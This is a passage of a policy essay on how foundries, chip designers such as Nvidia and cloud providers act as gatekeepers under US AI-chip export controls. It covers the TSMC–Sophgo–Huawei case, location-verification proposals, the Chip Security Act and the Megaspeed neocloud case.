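A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, how big each chip is, how many wafers it ships and who pays for them. It also holds the customer's design file, but this is of limited use. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, explained that contracts can bar a foundry from analysing the file, and that even when they don't, it is hard to judge a chip's performance from it.

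The foundry knows even less once the wafers leave. A separate packaging company may combine several chips in one package or add high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that AI processors need. A chip that seemed modest at the foundry can then become part of a powerful processor.

As with the hospital's chatbot, access risk is the only kind of risk a foundry can usefully act on. Only a few foundries can make the chips that the United States controls, while there are many designers and packaging firms. The Bureau gave this as its reason for collecting reports from the foundries.

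American law reaches factories in Taiwan because making advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools. The United States claims authority over chips made with them, even if neither the foundry nor its customer is American.

### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei is on the Entity List, a US register of organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. But in October 2024, TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B processor that TSMC had made (Bloomberg, 2024). TSMC told the US authorities after hearing of the discovery, according to *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024).

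The processor matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) repeated a Reuters report that Huawei had used Sophgo as a proxy to place orders. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List.

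Some technology journalists doubted that Huawei could have had its AI processors made at TSMC without the foundry knowing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it impossible to sneak such a complex design past the foundry through an intermediary. Heise online's *Surprise* also said TSMC would have known what it was producing, and noted that Huawei had reportedly stockpiled TSMC chips in 2020.

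The stockpile theory doesn't fit the match with Sophgo's design. The more serious objection is that even if TSMC's engineers recognised a large AI processor, they would not have found it odd that an AI company such as Sophgo had ordered one. But since October 2022, shipping a chip above a set performance level to China had required a licence, whoever the buyer was. So TSMC should have questioned the order even if it had never suspected Huawei. It is not publicly known whether Sophgo misdescribed the chip or TSMC failed to check.

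Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimates that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). The House Select Committee on China (2026) also puts the total in the millions and says the chips were delivered in 2023 and 2024.

In April 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation (The Japan Times, 2025). The law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the unlawful sales (Taiwan News), so a $1 billion penalty would imply at least $500 million in such sales. As of early December 2026, neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department seems to have announced a settlement.

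### The rule of January 2025

Before the Sophgo case, a foundry was supposed to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The Bureau concluded that this warning sign was too narrow, because chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into something bigger.

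The rule it issued on 16 January 2025 relies less on customers' descriptions and more on facts that factories can measure. Alan Estevez, then the official in charge of export controls, described it as "holding foundries accountable for verifying that their chips are not being diverted", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). A foundry works through it like this:

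1. It checks the process. The rule covers logic chips, which compute rather than store data, if the foundry makes them with a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with transistors that are not flat.
2. If the chip is covered, the foundry must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip, in the category the regulations call 3A090.a. The foundry then needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world. Packaging companies must make the same presumption, but firms further down the chain need not.
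3. The foundry can rebut the presumption through the designer. The designer must be "approved" or "authorised", and must state that the chip's performance falls below the limit.
4. Or it can rebut the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It must then attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
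5. Or an approved packaging company can do the packaging and attest to the same count.

The Bureau began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet, and 24 approved packaging companies. There was no list of authorised designers. Until 13 April 2026, a designer counted as authorised if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, had no Chinese parent, and let the foundry report on it to the Bureau every quarter. Since then, a designer also has to apply for approval, and its authorised status lapses 180 days after it applies, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025) explains.

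The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a chip measures 200 square millimetres and the process fits 100 million transistors into each one, the count is 20 billion and the chip passes. If the customer wants two of these chips in one package, the count is 40 billion and the foundry needs a licence. This is why it matters so much under the rule who does the packaging.

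The foundry also fills in a vetting form for each authorised designer. The form covers whether the company lacks a website, has a phone number from a different country than its address, or claims to be large when public records show only a handful of staff. It also covers whether the company's senior engineers also work for an organisation on a US restricted list, whether a freight company is the final destination, and whether somebody is paying too much. The foundry must investigate any "yes" it can't explain before going ahead.

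This rule would have made it harder for Sophgo to get chips. As a Chinese company, it could not have been approved or authorised. It could still have had chips made, but only if TSMC or an approved company packaged them and vouched for the transistor count. Buying unpackaged processors and having them packaged elsewhere would have required a licence.

In Kraakman's terms, the foundry is mostly a bouncer, and its quarterly reports also make it a whistleblower. The government took over much of the judgement by deciding which designers to trust. It also made detection easier, since a foundry can check which process it is using and a chip's area without studying the design.

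### Eighteen months of doubt

The rule had a weak legal foundation. The requirement for a licence to ship anywhere in the world came from another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had published a day earlier. It would have rationed AI chips to most countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

The foundries' remaining duty was then unclear. On one reading, a foundry still had to presume that an advanced chip was controlled but needed a licence only for places such as China, so it could ship bare processors to an unvetted designer in a third country without any of the checks. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Bureau that this kind of export had supplied Huawei through Sophgo, and asked it to confirm that the foundry rule still applied.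 He added that many chip companies already seemed to be following the stricter reading. The doubt may therefore have weakened future prosecutions more than it changed what foundries did.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang. Most of the attention went to its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad and to new licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule also changed the foundry rule to give the government oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere, according to the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

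If the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of those five countries, or in a country already on the US lists of concern, keeping the transistor count below the limit no longer helps. According to the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* (2026), the only remaining route is through an approved or authorised designer. The newspaper describes the target as Chinese-funded companies in South-East Asia that split a design into parts below the limit and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

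The table shows how a foundry could clear an advanced logic chip without a licence for four kinds of customer.

| Designer | January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, on the approved list | Nvidia's own statement | Nvidia's own statement |
| Japanese start-up, not on the list | Its own statement plus quarterly reports, or a transistor count | A transistor count, or its own statement for 180 days after applying for approval |
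| Singapore-owned firm, not on the list | A transistor count | None, until the Bureau approves the firm |
| Chinese firm | A transistor count | None |

Chinese companies can't join the approved list, so under the rule in the last row, even a modest Chinese car or phone chip now appears to need a licence if a foundry makes it at 16 nanometres or below.

The interim rule also formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. Moolenaar had suggested pairing that step with a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies. The Bureau's summary describes no such requirement, only tighter rules for designers in the listed countries. In an unlisted country, a front company that hides its owners behind nominees may therefore still be able to buy bare processors unless the foundry finds out who they are. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues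 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the Bureau will take comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

### What compliance costs, and what a breach costs

The paperwork is cheap. The Bureau expected the January 2025 rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year, and 1,704 other submissions taking 385 hours in total. That is about 14 minutes per submission, which seems very little time to find out who owns a company that wants to hide its ownership. Even if each took 20 times as long, the cost would be trivial for a company the size of TSMC.

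Lost orders cost more, but the losses are limited. The Bureau says that designers in Taiwan and the mostly allied countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and most of the well-known ones are on the approved list. Customers have booked all of TSMC's capacity at its newest processes, so it can sell a refused customer's wafers to someone else. Older processes may have spare capacity, so refusing an order there could cost the foundry revenue. Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas examined the rule in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* for the Washington think tank CSIS. They cite reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders for packaging at plants in China even when an approved company owned the plant. If TSMC is giving up sales the rule allows, it probably considers the legal risk serious.

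A foundry's financial incentive to refuse suspicious orders depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. Suppose a foundry would make $200 million in profit on $500 million of suspicious orders. If the government imposed the maximum penalty of $1 billion, refusing the orders would be more profitable whenever the chance of getting caught was above 20%. But the government doesn't always impose the maximum. In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of illicit sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). At that rate the foundry would owe $250 million, and refusing would be more profitable only if the chance of getting caught was above 80%.

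Bosch also avoided prosecution because it cooperated, the first company to do so under a new Justice Department policy, as Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports. Such leniency rewards a foundry for coming forward, but too much of it makes the original sale less risky. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say they are becoming tougher, claiming an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties for export violations compared with the Biden administration. Those penalties cover all kinds of goods, and a few big cases could account for most of the total.

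Losing American tools would punish a foundry much more than any fine, since it could not keep making advanced chips without them. The threat is believable against a small foundry but much less so against TSMC, because Nvidia, Apple and AMD depend on its factories and cutting it off would stop their production too. Boeing had a similar problem with Spirit AeroSystems, which it kept afloat because nobody else could build its fuselages. The government can still hurt TSMC with fines or by investigating its customers.

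Detection is the weakest part of the arrangement. TechInsights found the Huawei chip by buying a product and opening it, after TSMC had shipped millions of the chips. If a government regularly bought and dismantled Chinese accelerators, it would be more likely to catch a breach. That would give every foundry more reason to check its customers before shipping, without adding to its paperwork.

### What foundries and packaging companies object to

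Most of the industry's complaints are about chips that nobody would use for AI. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all American chipmakers by revenue and many foreign ones, asked the Bureau to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It accepted that small chips can be joined into larger ones, so it offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or direct connections to other chips. That seems a reasonable compromise, and the November rule makes the exemption more urgent for small designers in Singapore or Brazil, who have lost the easier route.

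The association also wanted relief for shared prototype wafers, on which several customers split the cost of trying out their designs. A batch usually yields a few hundred chips of each design, and the association proposed a limit of 600 per customer. At that limit, a smuggler would need 5,000 batches to match the estimated Sophgo shipments. The association also sought relief for foundries' own test chips, which go out for packaging and come straight back.

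If a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packaging company's statement about the finished product before it can ship the wafers. The product doesn't exist yet at that point, so the packaging company can only vouch for a plan. The association also asked whether "dummy" transistors count. Designers add these non-working parts to keep the layers even, and a formula based on area doesn't distinguish them from working ones.

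The association's request to approve every subsidiary of an approved company is harder to accept. The association argued that foreign rivals would otherwise take the business. But the Bureau excluded Chinese-owned companies because they might come under pressure to give foundries false information, and an American company's plant in China could come under the same pressure.

In South Korea the worry is about customers. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, and small designers without their own approval had relied on companies like these to get chips out quickly. Samsung has less than a tenth of TSMC's share of the foundry market, so it probably has more to lose than TSMC by turning those designers away.

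Lin and Harithas add that foundries carry the heaviest compliance burden under the rule, and they doubt the Bureau can check everything companies would send it. If it can't, the reports will mostly help investigators reconstruct a diversion after the chips are gone.

### When the customer has another factory

A foundry's refusal to make a chip has less effect if a Chinese foundry will make it instead. For some time analysts thought SMIC made the Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of a 910B attributed to SMIC with the original Ascend 910, made by TSMC, and found big differences, including fewer cores in the newer chip. Bloomberg took the 2024 discovery of TSMC-made chips in the 910B as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips of its own. SMIC and TSMC may have made different batches, with Huawei using TSMC's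 chips because SMIC couldn't supply enough good ones.

TSMC's refusal achieves less as SMIC's processes improve, and the November rule may help SMIC improve them. Chinese designers of ordinary chips who can't get a licence will need another factory, and if they choose SMIC, their orders would help pay for its next generation of equipment.

There is still a case for the controls. SMIC would have needed time to make three million processors, if it could have made them at all. Lin and Harithas describe export controls as "speed bumps" that give the United States limited time to extend its lead. They warn that American control over foreign factories will last only as long as those factories need American technology.

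## Chip designers: what a supplier can require after the sale

The foundry rule makes it harder for a company like Sophgo to have its own chips made, but it doesn't stop resellers from shipping to China the chips that TSMC lawfully makes for Nvidia. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments routed via South-East Asia. Nvidia is closer to those sales than TSMC is, and its chips need its software for years after they are sold.

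### What a designer can refuse, forbid or build in

A designer's simplest tool is to refuse a sale, which works well while AI chips are scarce. But a designer can only refuse buyers it knows about. Many chips pass through server makers and resellers, and smugglers buy through companies that look harmless. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

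Contract terms can reach a little further. The US government licenses some sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the licence holder must identify and document users further down the chain, restrict resale, and prevent outsiders from using the chips remotely without permission. The institute expects these terms to be very hard to verify inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. A contract also binds only the firms that sign it, which usually don't include smugglers.

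The designer's software gives it longer-lasting influence over customers. An AI chip needs drivers, firmware and programming tools, and the designer could stop supplying updates to a customer that broke the rules. The versions already installed would keep working, so the customer would fall behind slowly. Software licences can also forbid particular uses. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its gaming-card drivers to bar most use in data centres, but Chinese firms later put the cards into AI servers anyway, and Nvidia had no practical way of noticing.

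Features built into the chip depend less on the buyer's honesty. In 2021 Nvidia wanted its gaming cards to go to gamers rather than cryptocurrency miners, so it gave the RTX 3060 a check that detected Ethereum mining and halved the mining speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. By May 2022 mining software could bypass the check on most of the cards that had it.

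That is about as close as a chip designer has come to restricting what its customers compute, and it was possible only because Ethereum mining uses memory in an unusual, recognisable way. Bad medical advice has no such pattern, because the chip performs the same kind of multiplication whether the hospital's chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to come in or to stay at home. A designer might learn to tell a very large training run from a small job, but not a dangerous model from a safe one. Nearly everything a designer can enforce therefore concerns access risk.

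A chip designer could refuse to supply a model developer whose models it considered dangerous, which would affect the developer immediately. But the designer would be judging models it hasn't tested, and the refusal would disrupt the developer's harmless work too. Nvidia also has a financial reason to keep supplying several of the leading developers, because it has invested in them.

### How a chip can show where it is

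Since the weak point is what happens after the sale, most proposals concentrate on location verification, a way of checking that a chip is still roughly where it should be. The leading method uses response times:

1. A landmark, meaning a server at a known place, sends the chip a message.
2. The chip replies with proof of its identity, so that another machine can't easily answer for it.
3. The landmark measures how long the reply took.
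4. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

The greatest possible distance is the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose Nvidia sells chips for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, just across the border from Singapore. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away by cable. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

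A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because a busy network or an indirect cable route also adds delay. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls. Delay-based checks reveal only the chip's rough location, not the data it is processing.

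Telemetry, the routine data that servers send about their operation, can supplement the timing. It might show, for example, that a thousand chips installed together are still reporting together. An engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a related method in which neighbouring systems keep checking that the others are still there. This doesn't reveal their exact location, but a thief would have to move all of them together to avoid detection.

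The most careful assessment of ways to track chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and rates response-time checks backed by physical inspections above video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail chips in. Relying on inspections alone would cost more as the number of chips grows.

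Estimates of the cost differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, put a software-only scheme at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is under $10 each, for chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two estimates probably cover different things, since CSET's is for a central system with its own servers and inspectors who follow up suspicious results.

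CSET is also more cautious about the benefits of location checks, concluding that they would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs but have significant shortcomings that the policy debate has largely ignored. The checks work only on chips that can respond, and they depend on a chip's security holding up while someone else has possession of it. Smugglers who know about the checks will look for ways around them, so the checks are likely to catch careless diversion more often than well-funded operations.

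A chip may change hands several times, so if each owner must report on its own chips, smugglers will eventually be responsible for reporting themselves. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, which could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the designers or a trusted third party. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A designer running them would have such a conflict, because it would lose a customer whenever it reported one.

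### Licences for five more countries

The Bureau's interim rule of November 2026 gives designers another reason to find out where their chips go. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. Morrison Foerster explains that a seller doesn't need a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. A seller can therefore supply an American cloud company's data centre in Johor without a licence, but needs one to supply a Malaysian competitor.

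This is a crude way to sort buyers, and much of the burden falls on honest ones. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, said Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He did not oppose safeguards, and said his company would gladly install tracking software if that helped customers get approval. A licence officer could ease approval for buyers who agree to let someone check on their chips.

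### Nvidia's change of course

Nvidia already had suitable software. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a Reuters report, described it as an optional update for data-centre owners. It would track the performance of their graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips Nvidia sells for AI, and estimate the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia named the tool Fleet Intelligence and presented it mainly as a free way to manage large numbers of GPUs.

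On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau audits them. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold.

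The company also reorganised its management. A new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board. The chief security officer and a vice president in charge of a new team on intelligence and national security will report directly to the chief executive. The board had already created a committee to oversee export controls.

The requirement covers neoclouds but not universities, or resellers that never run a data centre, so it would miss some of the smuggling that C4ADS described. If Nvidia's own servers still do the checking, it also has the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid. How strongly it binds neoclouds depends on whether Nvidia refuses to supply more chips to those that switch the tool off.

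Until then Nvidia had mostly resisted this kind of control. It had opposed the Diffusion Rule, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) notes, and had not endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Foster's account is the only evidence for the remark, but Nvidia had little doubt that the method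 worked, since it had been demonstrating the software for months before its release.

| Date | Congress and the government | Nvidia and its trade association |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lawmakers introduce the Chip Security Act | |
| December 2025 | | Nvidia announces Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool |
| March 2026 | A House committee approves the Act | The association opposes it |
| 19 November 2026 | The licence rule takes effect | |
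| 30 November 2026 | | Nvidia makes the tool compulsory for non-US neoclouds |
| 3 December 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive testifies in the Senate | |

Nvidia developed the tool and inspected customers' sites before any law required it to, but it made tracking compulsory only after the licence rule and a scandal over its own sales. In mid-November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after press reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under US investigation for smuggling. The board reinstated him 11 days later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, points out that the announcement came the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress.

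Nvidia faced suspicion from both parties at the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether American companies can be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Scott told Nvidia to preserve all its documents on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify selling chips to China. If Nvidia announced its measures to calm Congress, it did so too late to affect that hearing.

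### What Nvidia gains and loses by policing customers

The buyers Nvidia would have to police can be very large. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Megaspeed alone. Refusing such a customer costs Nvidia little while chips are scarce, but would cost more if they became plentiful.

Nvidia also risks losing customers to rivals if it alone insists on tracking. A neocloud that objected could order from AMD or buy the TPUs that Google now sells more widely. A law covering every American designer would remove that risk. Minimum standards have a similar effect in Laufer and colleagues' game, where applying them to both firms lets each contribute without being exploited. By this reasoning, Nvidia should have welcomed the Chip Security Act.

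One explanation for Nvidia's reluctance is competition from Huawei, which American law wouldn't bind. But FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the Act, quotes former US official Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If that is even roughly right, few buyers outside China would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid a location check.

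Another possible explanation is that a designer takes on more responsibility when it knows more. Under the November rule, a seller's duties towards data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies depend on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. A designer with no location data can say it didn't know that a customer's chips had moved. Once its own servers have recorded them in the wrong country, it can't claim ignorance when it sells that customer more chips. Screening posts put Prodigy in a similar position. Requiring all designers to collect the data would stop any of them from benefiting by not collecting it.

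Government pressure on Nvidia weighs against all this, and it has been strong lately. The company's licences, its access to China and its chief executive's reputation all depend partly on Washington. But pressure after a scandal fades, which is a good reason to write the requirement into law.

### The Chip Security Act and its critics

The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in 2025, would have required advanced chips to contain "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a mechanism for exported chips, and it could accept on-site audits in place of response-time checks. The House Rules Committee's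 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also allowed an American company to certify that it still controlled its chips.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Act was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill along with two other chip bills. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Scott endorsed the measures on the day of the hearing, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says his was the last approval the negotiators needed. The final text was still pending in early December, so the Act was not yet law. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

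Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act is too weak because it calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. An owner that knows when inspectors are coming can move evidence before they arrive. The objection is sound, but the Commerce Department could meet it by making its visits unannounced, which the wording seems to allow.

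Industry's main complaint is about security. In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that hackers could exploit any hidden means of controlling a chip from outside. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found flaws. Foreign customers might also stop trusting American chips. That fear had some basis, because Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier to explain alleged backdoors in a chip it made for China.

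CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out reading it as a requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A location check only reports where the chip is. This answers most of the security objection, but any software that communicates with outside servers still needs protecting. Nvidia's statement accepted optional features that the user controls, and its rule for neoclouds has since made one such feature compulsory. The company would now find it difficult to argue that mandatory location checks are dangerous in themselves.

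Supporters also say verified chips would let Washington approve more exports, which would benefit Nvidia. Rudometkin's willingness to install the software suggests some sellers would accept that bargain.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a better objection. It argues that tracking isn't practical at scale and that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. CSET's findings weaken the first claim, but the second is right. The chips in Johor would respond to the Singapore landmark in 2 milliseconds whether the data centre had rented them to a hospital or to a supplier of the Chinese military.

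## Cloud providers: seeing and refusing customers

The company that runs the data centre in Johor knows who has rented its chips, which a location check can't show. It opened the customer's account, sends the bills and can end the service within minutes. A chip designer loses most of its control when it sells a chip, but a cloud provider keeps its chips and can decide every day whether to go on renting them out.

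### Four jobs for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that this position should carry legal duties, much as it does for airlines and banks. An airline keeps records of its passengers, checks their identity and refuses to board some of them. Far fewer companies can host the largest AI systems than can run a bank, so a regulator would supervise fewer firms. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers as a concept for debate, not a finished policy.

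| Role | What the provider can see or do | What it normally can't |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Guard the building, the hardware and the network | See how carefully the customer's staff protect their passwords and data |
| Keeping records | See the account holder, the payments, and how many chips ran for how long | See what the customer wanted the computing for |
| Verifying customers | Confirm an identity, recognise a large training run and estimate its size | See the training data or the code, or whether the developer ran a safety test |
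| Enforcing rules | Cut off an account | Block one model and leave the customer's other work running |

Security matters because a thief who copied the parameters of an unreleased model could run it without the developer's safeguards. Heim and colleagues judge that the larger providers' usual protections, combined with care by the customer, will probably stop opportunistic attackers, but not well-funded and persistent ones. Providers already have a commercial reason to keep models secure, since customers would leave a cloud that leaked their secrets. A legal standard would help most against government-backed attackers, because customers can't easily tell whether a provider could withstand them.

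Record keeping also takes little new effort, because providers already store most of this information for billing. The records are mainly useful after something has gone wrong. If a patient died after using the hospital's triage chatbot, the provider's records could show which account was running it at the time and on how many chips, but not the chatbot's replies to the patient.

Verifying what a customer is running takes more work, but a provider can often tell a training run from a public service without reading the customer's data. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange data. Use of a public service rises and falls with the time of day. The provider can also estimate how much computing a job used. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia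 H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 50,000 of them running at 40% of peak speed would pass that threshold in about 58 days. If a customer with that many chips said it was training several small models, the provider could check whether the chips had been working as one group.

A developer could avoid such checks by dividing its work among several providers, so that each sees only an innocent-looking part. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form so that the parts can be added up. They would also let a provider withhold computing power until the customer proves that it has notified the government about a large run.

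The provider cannot tell from any of this whether the model is dangerous. To find out, it would have to look at the customer's code and data, or use confidential computing, in which secure hardware hides the customer's work from the provider and can confirm which program ran. A developer might one day use confidential computing to prove that it ran a particular safety test without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues treat this as a research topic. Until it works, a provider can help enforce a rule about who may train large models, but can do little about model risk.

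Cutting off accounts, by contrast, is routine. Providers can also take milder steps, such as slowing a job down while they ask questions. But if a software firm runs ten products on one account, the provider can't remove a single faulty chatbot without looking inside the account.

### The identity checks that stalled

The United States began trying to make cloud providers check their customers before AI was the main concern. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying foreign customers' identities, because hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who train very capable models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that combined the two requirements. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and collect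 their name, address, payment details, contact details and internet addresses.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The department could still finish the identity-check rule under the 2021 order, but it does not seem to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

Heim and colleagues supported the general idea and wanted to extend it to domestic customers who use computing power on the scale of the most advanced models. They also warned that some measures then under discussion might be too broad. That criticism was fair, because the proposal covered a foreigner renting one small server for a website as well as a company renting 10,000 AI chips. Checking only the largest customers would cost much less, since providers normally negotiate contracts with them anyway.

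Even a careful check can miss who owns the customer if it covers only the account holder. The customer may be a properly registered company in Singapore whose owner is in China, as happened with Megaspeed.

### Megaspeed

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes how firms like Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud, built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, then sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies that could not lawfully buy the chips. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. This made Megaspeed, a spin-off of a Chinese gaming company, the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in the region.

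One of Megaspeed's customers helped to pay for its chips. In January 2024, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore firm owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance that June, and that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit for rented computing power. Such deposits are standard for neoclouds, which wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. A neocloud in that position can hardly act as a gatekeeper, because refusing the customer would mean giving up the business it was set up to serve.

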